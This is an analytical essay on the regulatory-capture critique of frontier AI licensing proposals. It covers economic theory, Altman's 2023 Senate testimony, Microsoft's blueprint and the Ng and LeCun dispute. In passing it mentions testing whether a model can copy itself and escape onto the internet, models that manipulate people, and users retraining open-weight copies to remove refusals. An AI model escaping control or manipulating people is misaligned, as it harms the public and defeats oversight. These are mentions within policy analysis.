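# The regulatory-capture argument against frontier AI safety rules, 2023 to 2026

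## What regulatory capture means and what the AI version of the argument claims

Since 2023 politicians, companies and researchers have argued over who gains from safety rules for artificial intelligence. Several large AI companies have warned that systems like their own could one day cause a catastrophe, and some of them have asked governments to regulate. Critics say the companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would shut out smaller rivals and developers who give their models away. The best-known critics are Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of AI businesses; Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the dispute began; and Marc Andreessen, whose venture-capital firm invests in AI start-ups. Politicians in London, Brussels and Washington repeated the accusation. People were still making it in late 2026, and by then the dispute had moved from licences to whether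 companies should slow their work down.

The critics call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. The rules they object to mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The idea of regulatory capture is much older than AI, and scholars have disagreed for decades about what counts as proof of it.

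### Where the idea comes from

Discussions of regulatory capture usually start with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates primarily for that industry's benefit, rejecting the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the words "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have attached them to it ever since.

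Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, power over substitute products, and price-fixing. He argued that firms would often rather have entry control than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. By his figures, oil import quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. He also found limits on entry in airlines and trucking. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938. In trucking, more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year while the number of licensed carriers fell.

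Stigler's truck example is the closest to the AI case, because the powerful industry in it tried to restrict a substitute for its own product. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and the railways responded by pushing for state weight limits on trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and therefore competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler compared limits across the states and found them looser where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better.

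Stigler wrote that small firms have more influence in politics than in a market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received the equivalent of 11.4 percent of their daily consumption, while the largest received 3.8 percent. His theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the biggest companies gain the most from regulation, which fits awkwardly with the way people now use it.

Later writers qualified Stigler's thesis. A contributor to the economics site ProMarket noted in 2021 that it "runs into difficulty" in explaining how regulation begins, because industries have often opposed new rules. Another ProMarket essayist wrote that Stigler "overclaims". The objection about new rules is important for AI because nearly all AI rules are new.

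Critics of AI safety rules also borrow terms from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He explained this as a coalition of groups that support the same law for different reasons. Baptists lobby to close bars on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers want the same law because it closes their competitors for a day. The two groups don't have to lie or even speak to each other. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude". Andreessen applied it to AI in 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and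 chief executives as the bootleggers.

### Capturing an agency and asking for a barrier

People use "capture" for two rather different events. In one, firms gradually win over the regulator that already supervises them. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed theories of how this happens, with an emphasis on utilities. The mechanisms include the revolving door (officials moving to and from industry jobs), lobbying through information, and plain pressure. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, a later article, takes from him a definition of this kind, in which regulated firms manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them.

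The second kind of capture may involve no regulator at all. An industry, or part of it, asks the legislature for a new rule because the rule will be a barrier to entry, a cost or requirement that protects existing firms from new competitors. Most critics who make this argument about AI mean this second kind. They could hardly have meant the first in the United States in 2023, since there was no AI licensing agency to capture. Stigler's own best examples, truck weights and occupational licences, were also mostly the work of legislatures, as Carpenter and Moss observe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014).

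The two can happen together, as when a company helps design an agency and then influences it in its own favor. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against a central AI regulator partly because of this risk, adding that the process "need not be a corrupt one". It also names other groups that have reason to influence such a regulator because AI might put them under economic pressure, including lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry. On that view, AI's opponents could capture an AI regulator as easily as AI developers could.

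Firms can also use their influence to get less regulation. Carpenter, a political scientist, and Moss, a historian of regulation, call it corrosive capture when firms get a rule weakened, left unenforced or removed against the public interest. One tool they describe is preemption, in which federal law or a federal agency overrides state rules. In the book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that industry now probably presses for less regulation considerably more often than for more. They say this is partly because every firm in an industry can agree on lower costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

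A company may also want a regulator to satisfy public demand for supervision. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. The commission, he wrote, satisfied that demand while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one interested observer expected to happen. The letter still describes a motive other than keeping out newcomers, and that motive could also lie behind an AI company's call for regulation.

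### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture far too easily. They define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. In their view, anyone alleging capture should offer an account of the public interest that opponents could in principle show to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

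Showing that an industry had a motive to seek a rule, or that it benefited from one, is not enough to establish capture. On motive, Carpenter and Moss quote the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." On benefit, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard for cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and concluded that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. That may be true, but a rule can also survive because American institutions make any rule hard to change, or because the public likes it. Carpenter and Moss wanted far more evidence before choosing among these explanations.

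Carpenter and Moss may set the bar for proving capture too high. They regard airline regulation as the nearest thing to a proven case, but say that even there the proof of industry intent and action "remains elusive". They also accept that their test may miss real instances of capture. The test is also hard to apply to AI, because a bill that no legislature has passed cannot have been "consistently or repeatedly" directed toward any interest. Much of what critics said about licensing in 2023 was therefore a forecast of capture, which can be reasonable on thinner evidence than a finding of capture would need.

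Proving that a rule was captured doesn't show that it should be repealed. Moss and Carpenter consider a regulation worth having if its benefits minus its costs, B − K, reach some minimum, η. Capture causes a further loss, C. Capture is strong if B − K − C falls below η, in which case the public would be better off without the regulation or with a complete replacement. Otherwise capture is weak, and the regulation is worse than it could be but still better than nothing. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. For AI rules, B depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophes are, so evidence about lobbying can't by itself establish whether capture is strong or weak.

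### Why publishing a model changes the burden

In this dispute, a licensing rule forbids building or releasing a model without prior government permission. Legislators can spare small projects by adding a compute threshold, which limits the rule to developers who train a model with at least a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for example, is a hundred trillion trillion operations, far more than a university laboratory will use. The threshold is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure in advance.

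Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and modify it. People often call these models open source, but the term is loose because the developer may still keep the training data private.

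A law might require developers to prevent dangerous uses of a model after release and to shut the model down if it proves hazardous. A company that sells access can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, correct the model quickly and, as a last resort, switch it off. It probably does most of this already for commercial reasons. A company that has published a model's weights can do none of this for copies on other people's machines, and users can retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses anything. The law would therefore add a running cost for companies that sell access, while companies that publish weights could comply only by not publishing them.

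A licence requirement would have the same effect as the ban if officials approved only developers who can show control after release, though it looks more even-handed because both companies fill in the same forms. Officials may also hesitate longer over a release that nobody can undo. The law would have to settle whether everyone who modifies a published model needs a licence.

Licensing also burdens small developers more than large ones. Suppose the tests, paperwork and lawyers that a licence requires cost $2 million. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20 percent for a start-up that takes in $10 million, and it would end a volunteer project. A compute threshold removes most of this problem for developers who fall below it, but it doesn't help a small company whose product depends on a large open-weight model that now needs a licence from its developer's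 regulator. A developer's size also doesn't determine whether its models are open. Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, published the weights of its Llama models, while many start-ups sell only access to theirs.

Supporters of such rules argue that the burden on open-weight models is heavier because the hazard is greater. If a published model turns out to help people build weapons, no one can recall it. Critics see a rule that outlaws the free substitute, much as the Texas limit restricted the trucks that competed with trains. Readers can't tell from the rule's text which side is right about why it was proposed.

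### Three claims and what each predicts

The regulatory-capture argument about AI contains three separate claims. The motive claim is that AI companies warn of catastrophe to gain regulation that protects them. The effect claim is that safety rules would entrench large firms, whatever anyone's motive. The risk claim is that the catastrophic dangers cited to justify the rules are unreal or greatly overstated.

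Critics often combine these claims, though a person can hold one without the others. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues mainly from the effects of rules, and that argument would work just as well if every AI executive were sincere. Dickinson, a law professor, wants courts to apply existing law on injury, contract and fraud to AI in place of new statutes, and expects rules written for one technology to entrench incumbents. The gains from a badly designed rule go to a few organised companies, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else.

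Yandle's own story shows that a bad motive does not make a danger unreal. The bootlegger profits from the Sunday law, and drink still ruins some of the people who buy it. The motive does make testimony less valuable, so if the only reason to believe in a danger is the word of a company that gains from saying so, a sensible listener looks for another source. But the company's interest is not evidence that the danger is absent.

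Drug regulation is the reverse case, in which a sincere warning leads to a rule that favours incumbents. American law requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, and few people doubt that unsafe drugs are a real worry. The economist Sam Peltzman argues, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that established firms can bear the high cost of that proof far more easily than small innovators can. He says much the same of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer and led many smaller ones to exit. He thinks such rules may be worth having on balance.

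If the motive claim is true, the lobbying record should show it, and researchers have begun to examine that record. Companies that warn of catastrophe should press for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, especially licensing, both in public and when bills are being negotiated. They should resist exemptions for small developers, which would defeat the purpose, and show little enthusiasm for rules whose costs fall only on the largest firms. The warnings should come mostly from people with a commercial stake. If the same companies spend their money on diluting bills, delaying them or seeking preemption, the motive claim is doubtful and corrosive capture describes them better. A company that praises regulation in general but fights each bill would be hard to classify. It might be cynical, it might dislike the drafts, or it might want what Olney wanted, which was supervision that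 satisfied the public but was mostly nominal.

The effect claim is about costs, so budgets and release decisions matter more here than speeches. If it holds, entrants should spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance than incumbents do, and some should give up, sell their companies or stay below the threshold to avoid the rule. Open-weight developers should delay releases or stop publishing their strongest models, and should cite the law as the reason. Only spending beyond what developers would have spent anyway counts, because a developer that already tests its models loses little when testing becomes compulsory. If the rule binds only a handful of very rich companies and open releases continue at the same rate, the effect claim fails for that rule, regardless of what its sponsors intended.

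The risk claim is the hardest of the three to test because the predicted catastrophes lie in the future, and a year without one is weak evidence that they won't happen. But some evidence can still accumulate. If the dangers are largely invented, third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test or audit a developer's models) should keep finding that more capable models give no serious help with weapons or cyberattacks and stay within the limits their operators set. Warnings about particular models should also look mistaken a year or two later. If the dangers are real, evaluators should find dangerous abilities growing with each generation, and incidents should begin to occur outside the laboratory. Even then, the step from a damaging incident to a catastrophe would be an inference, and people who agree on every incident could disagree about it.

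## The licensing proposals of 2023 and the first accusations

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. People who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture have cited that testimony ever since. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rush transcript published the same day.

### What Altman asked for

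In his opening statement, Altman suggested only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman said he would create an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. He would set safety standards as tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job, and offered to recommend people who could.

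Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law would cover. Altman said a compute threshold was the easiest line to draw, and that regulators could raise or lower it as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a capability threshold, though it is harder to define. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named a model that can persuade or manipulate people and one that can help create novel biological agents. He said start-ups, individual researchers and the open-source community could keep working below the threshold under a different framework, though "there still may need to be some rules there".

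Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman said it might slow American companies so much that China pulled ahead, or impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He thought the pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had just asked for a safety review modelled on drug approval, then called the second danger regulatory capture. He told Welch that rules could be so heavy that "only the big players can do it". One of the first people to raise capture in this debate was therefore a supporter of licensing.

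Altman was less careful when Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of AI in a few companies. He saw both danger and benefit in it, the benefit being that a government has fewer firms to watch. That is a fair point about supervision, but it is also one an incumbent would like a regulator to believe.

Altman said little about catastrophe at the hearing, so if he was using fear to promote licensing, he did so with some restraint. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus remarked that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, and only then did Altman say that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". He told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not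 need a licensing agency, and that he had in mind later systems closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

### How the senators and smaller companies reacted

Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, though Stigler had argued that industries often seek it for their own benefit. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, and wanted an agency that could put a developer out of business. Altman agreed with him. Welch had also concluded that Congress needed an agency, and cited as a precedent the commission it had set up to restrain the railroads. Richard Olney had called that commission's supervision almost entirely nominal.

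The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, and when Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she said she didn't think so. Under further questioning, she agreed that some AI tools might need a licence.

Several senators worried about capture without accusing Altman of anything. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that rules can help big companies grow bigger, and that companies would easily outmaneuver an agency without its own scientists. Even so, he called the industry's willingness to take part "genuine and authentic", and Marcus, who was sitting beside Altman, vouched for Altman's sincerity.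 By September, however, Hawley and Blumenthal had published a framework for AI legislation that included licences from an independent oversight body.

Objections from smaller companies and their allies were mostly about the effects of regulation. *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats*, a newsletter essay, recalled a leaked Google memo from a few weeks before the hearing. The memo warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. The essay explicitly declines to question Altman's motives and argues that a licence would create the missing moat anyway, against domestic competitors who obey the law but not against foreign ones who ignore it. Fortune (2023) collected similar complaints in September. Muddu Sudhakar, chief executive of the AI company Aisera, thought heavy-handed rules would choke American leadership while foreign governments subsidised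 their own firms. A blogger in the same article accepted that AI would be an existential risk within decades, yet opposed regulating it now because the work would move overseas and the rules would favour Big Tech.

### Microsoft's blueprint

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and the host of GPT-4, published its own licensing proposal nine days after the hearing. *Governing AI* (2023) endorsed Altman's call and supported a new regulator to run the scheme. Applicants for a licence would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, have internal and outside experts test it before release, and monitor it afterwards. Microsoft wanted this to apply only to a "small number" of very advanced models. Like Altman, it considered a compute threshold an imperfect starting point and thought a capability test should replace it.

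Microsoft also went further than Altman by proposing licences for the data centres where developers test and deploy the most capable models. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security, and possibly for export controls. They would also check who their customers were in sensitive cases, and might have to report unusually large computing jobs. Microsoft sells data-centre capacity, so the licences would cover its own business. It said developers would still have several vendors to choose from and could build their own facilities if they met the standards.

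Microsoft promised to help governments define both the threshold and the requirements for a licence. Officials needed the expertise, since few of them had trained a large model. But the offer was also an example of what Dal Bó's review calls lobbying through information, and it would have given Microsoft some influence over the rules its competitors had to meet. When the Blumenthal-Hawley framework appeared, Microsoft wrote in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* that the framework embraced many of the company's own principles.

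### The *Frontier AI Regulation* paper

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made a longer case for such rules. Seven of its 24 authors, including three of the six lead authors, list an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The others come mostly from universities, think tanks and research institutes, and two work at a law firm. According to a note on the first page, not every author endorses every claim, and the authors do not speak for their employers. If Yandle's categories apply to these authors, the paper was a collaboration between bootleggers and Baptists.

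"Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons for regulating frontier models in particular. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly to people who remove the safeguards. The paper then proposes three "building blocks". The first is a process for writing safety standards. The second is registration and reporting, so that regulators know what developers are building, together with protection for whistleblowers. The third is some means of making developers comply. Voluntary certification is the mildest option, though the paper doubts it would be enough. A government could also empower an authority to penalise violations, or it could license the release of frontier models and perhaps their development.

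*Frontier AI Regulation* presents licensing as one option, not as its central demand. It also acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law. It says that models already on the market did not yet appear to have the dangerous capabilities it warns about, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

They warn against overregulating and stifling innovation as well as against moving too slowly. They want "multi-stakeholder processes" to develop the standards, which would at least involve people from outside the companies. Yandle has little faith in such processes. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he objects to continuous collaboration among companies, officials and citizen groups because it lets firms learn what their competitors are developing "as government referees look on". He would prefer fixed rules within which companies compete.

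### Andreessen's bootleggers

At the end of May, Altman and other AI executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later, Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his venture-capital firm, a16z, months before Andrew Ng made a similar charge in an interview. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen meant the essay as an answer to a "hysterical freakout" that he thought had reached Washington.

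He begins by calling the alarm about AI a moral panic, which he says can grow out of a legitimate concern but makes that concern harder to address. He then uses Yandle's terms to describe the people behind the demand for new laws. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open source. He adds that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI.

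Counting safety researchers as bootleggers weakens the theory. Yandle's bootlegger profits because the law closes his competitors. A safety researcher may well benefit from public concern about AI, but her salary doesn't depend on whether start-ups can compete with OpenAI. If anyone who earns a living from an opinion is a bootlegger, so is Andreessen, whose firm profits when AI start-ups do well and who argues against rules that might hinder them.

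Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are cynical operators who use the sincere campaigners as cover. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He says reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. But he infers the co-opting from the banks' growth, and Peltzman explains the law's effects through compliance costs, without any scheme. If Peltzman is right, the example supports the claim about regulation's effects but is very weak evidence about anyone's motives.

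Andreessen acknowledges that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and also argues against the risk claim directly. He writes that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that evolution has not given it a drive to survive, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He asks believers in catastrophe for a testable hypothesis, and says they mostly have no answer. Then he returns to motives and offers three explanations for their warnings. He says some builders of AI confess guilt to boast about the importance of their work, some experts are paid to be gloomy, and the rest belong to something like an apocalyptic cult.

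The toaster comparison answers only some of the fears behind licensing, because a model could help someone make a biological weapon without being alive or wanting anything. Altman had told the Senate that he would test models for that ability, and for the ability to copy themselves. These tests were crude in 2023, and passing one wouldn't prove a model safe, but they did check specific hypotheses about what a model could do.

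Andreessen's policy, which includes no licensing, follows from the cartel theory. He would let big AI companies build as fast and aggressively as they can but not let them achieve regulatory capture. Start-ups would have the same freedom, and open-source AI could spread freely and compete with both. Governments would work with companies to use AI to defend against its misuse, and to ensure that the West, not China, dominates the technology.

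### Gurley's talk

In September Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture-capital firm Benchmark and an early backer of Uber, made the argument in a talk at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. The talk was titled "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. According to Mollman (2023), Gurley asked the audience to yell "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!", and they did.

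*Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (Blank, 2023) describes a talk in which Gurley first discussed how regulatory capture had harmed innovation, with horror stories from telecoms, electronic health records and Covid antigen tests. He then turned to the premature regulation of AI and why the incumbents supported it. The stories from other industries may persuade a listener that capture is common, which makes it more likely in AI, but they don't show that a particular AI proposal would cause it. Like Andreessen, Gurley invests in the sort of company that an entry barrier would hurt. Blank, who has started several technology companies, didn't dispute that capture happens, but he objected that Gurley's advice to stay far from Washington was bad for start-ups entering a regulated market.

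### The case that does not need a motive

The most careful early critique came from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023). *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published on 10 June, argues first that governments couldn't enforce a licence. Malicious developers would ignore it, so officials would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. As chips and algorithms improve, training a model of any given ability takes less computing power, so officials would have to monitor ever smaller customers. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

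They also give the example of Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, which took 384 graphics processors 60 days to train. They estimate that this cost under $1 million. At the hourly rates they quote, from $1.44 to $4.10 per processor, training would cost between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes rates near the low end, though they point out that bulk buyers generally pay less. Either way, many companies could afford it. They admit that a licence confined to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but think it would gain a few years at most.

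Their second argument is that licensing would concentrate the industry in a handful of companies and make several risks worse. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single security flaw affects them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, one person may be rejected everywhere. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and could influence the opinions of the people who talk to them. They raise regulatory capture last, saying that lobbying for a licensing regime "can be seen as" capture and that success would make it easier for AI companies to dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, lobbying is at most an attempt at capture. The rest of their argument does not depend on the motives of AI executives.

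A licensing rule can be both unenforceable and a threat to competition if honest companies obey it and dishonest ones don't. The rule would then remove lawful competitors without stopping the criminals. This problem is worse for a cheap model like Falcon than for one that needs thousands of chips in a few known data centres. A supporter of licensing might accept that it gains only a few years but argue that they are worth having if somebody uses them to prepare. Two weeks later, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that AI companies publish transparency reports instead.

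Other scholars criticized licensing for reasons unrelated to who wanted it. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that a single AI regulator would duplicate or contradict agencies that already have authority over AI in their own fields. It also points out that a term like "dangerous capabilities" has no self-evident meaning for officials to apply. Daniel Carpenter, the co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, has studied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because it is hard to say what the product is. Brookings published the opposite objection, that licensing would do too little, especially if it applied only to the most capable systems. Exemptions that protect start-ups would leave smaller models unlicensed, and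 Altman himself had told Welch that a small model could cause great harm.

### How well the accusation fitted the proposals

Andreessen was right that large AI companies wanted the government to decide who may build the most powerful models. Altman and Microsoft had both said so publicly. Microsoft's proposal comes closest to the cartel Andreessen described, because it covers data centres as well as models and because the company offered to help write the requirements. Yandle similarly argues that Altman's motives may be altruistic ("who can know?"), but that a sheltered market could still give OpenAI an advantage while it helps set the standards everyone else must meet.

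The claim that licences would protect them from start-ups fits the facts less well. Someone who wants a barrier to entry should resist exemptions for entrants, but Altman volunteered one. His offer is evidence against the motive claim, though not strong, because a promise at a hearing is easy to make and OpenAI was meanwhile lobbying in Brussels for lighter treatment under the EU's AI Act. The exemption would also end at the threshold, so a start-up that wanted to build a model as capable as GPT-4's successor would need a licence like everyone else.

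How much a licence would protect incumbents depends on the cost of training frontier models. Altman told Booker that few companies would ever train them because of the resources required. If so, a licence would add little to the existing barrier, and OpenAI had less to gain from it than critics assumed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about falling costs, more developers would cross a fixed compute threshold every year, and the licence would begin to protect incumbents as cost excluded fewer competitors. An agency could prevent this by raising the threshold, but incumbents would have a reason to lobby against the change.

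The accusation is strongest for open-weight models. Neither Altman nor *Frontier AI Regulation* treated existing models as dangerous enough to need such rules, so open models like Falcon were not the target in 2023, though future ones might have been. Altman's off-the-cuff persuasion test could cover a fairly modest model. Microsoft would have licensed deployment of powerful models only in approved data centres, which rules out publishing the weights for anyone to run at home. It didn't describe this as a ban on open models and may not have thought of it as one, but a developer who published a covered model would have had no way to comply.

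The large companies also disagreed about what to ask for. IBM opposed a new agency at the same hearing. Google, in a policy paper that Microsoft quoted with approval, wanted governments to have existing regulators apply and update their own rules. Yandle still counts Google among the potential bootleggers because of a statement that favoured regulation across several agencies, but such regulation would not by itself create a cartel of licensed AI developers.

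## Ng, LeCun and the quarrel among AI researchers, October to December 2023

Until the autumn of 2023, the best-known people accusing AI companies of seeking capture were investors. In the last days of October, two eminent AI scientists, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, joined them. Some of the people they criticised were old friends. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and had taught Sam Altman at Stanford. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Hinton and Bengio now feared that AI could end in catastrophe, while Ng and LeCun were more worried about what governments might do in response. President Biden was about to sign an executive order on AI, and Britain was about to host an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, so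 both sides had reason to argue in public that week.

### Ng's interview and LeCun's post

Ng made the accusation in an interview with the Australian Financial Review. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him as calling it a bad idea that AI could end civilisation and another bad idea to impose burdensome licensing. Together, he said, they produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI, which would crush innovation. He added that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

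Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reports that Ng declined to discuss Altman specifically "because I can't read his mind". Ng also said no regulation would be better than what governments were proposing, though he favoured regulation that lawmakers had thought through.

Press summaries described Ng as accusing Big Tech of "lying", but the word doesn't appear in any of his quoted remarks. The headline of Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) uses a milder verb than the summary beneath it. An executive who inflates the danger of extinction, unlike one who lies about it, may believe in much of it.

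LeCun rejected the stronger word. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, he said he hadn't used it and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk". He thought they were wrong and exaggerating, and that a superiority complex led them to trust only themselves with AI.

Yet on 29 October LeCun had accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* also quotes the second phrase. LeCun thought Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition, and he later told Hinton that the two were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. These roles resemble Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that the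 executives, who are the bootleggers here, partly believe the safety argument. An executive can want a rule both because he thinks it necessary and because it suits him, and it is hard for outsiders to separate those motives. LeCun cited no lobbying record in his post that might help them do so.

The forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces LeCun's whole post. In it, he wrote that regulating research, as opposed to products, assumes that the people building AI are "incompetent, reckless, self-destructive, or evil", and that they are not. He seems to have trusted his rivals to build AI but not to influence legislation. That position is consistent, but his case against regulating research relied on the good character of the people he was accusing.

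LeCun argued that future AI systems would be safe because they would pursue objectives and people would build guardrails into those objectives. He excluded current language models, which aren't driven by objectives in his sense, so his reassurance applied only to a design that the leading companies were not yet selling. He also said that most academics didn't believe in doomsday and that Hinton, Bengio and two others were the vocal exceptions. But the week before, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts had published a policy paper asking companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That would take the same share of a rich laboratory's budget as of a poor one's, so a company looking for a barrier to entry would probably ask for something else.

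LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake in the debate. It had released Llama 2 in July, and a rule against publishing model weights would have hurt it badly. LeCun boasted on X that at least one Big Tech company, meaning Meta, was publishing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". The same week Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, compared fears about AI to the moral panics over video games and the bicycle. Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of OpenAI's interests should discount LeCun's reassurances for the same reason, and then look at the arguments.

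### The replies

Hinton, who had left Google in May, disputed the claim about motives. He wrote that Ng was treating the idea of extinction as a "big-tech conspiracy", and that this didn't fit with his having left the company to speak freely about the threat. His departure rebuts the theory that people fear extinction only because companies invented the threat. Companies could still be exploiting a fear that others hold sincerely, which is roughly what LeCun believed. Hinton's reply also doesn't address how licensing would affect start-ups.

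Elon Musk replied that the risk came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, not from "some startup in a garage". If so, a rule could cover those clusters and exempt startups. Ng worried that the people drafting rules would extend them beyond the clusters, or that startups would depend on a model that the rule did cover.

Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture in a CNBC interview, carried by NBC Chicago as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. The denial is weak evidence, since someone seeking capture would say the same. DeepMind was closely informing the British government's approach to AI before the summit, which is consistent with either the company wanting favours or the government needing expertise. The risks Hassabis listed were present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and future systems that people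 might fail to control. He wanted governments to start work on them before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". He described misuse as a matter of "proliferation" and access, which is the usual reason for restricting open-weight models, but he did not respond in the interview to LeCun's warning that such restrictions would leave AI in a few companies' hands.

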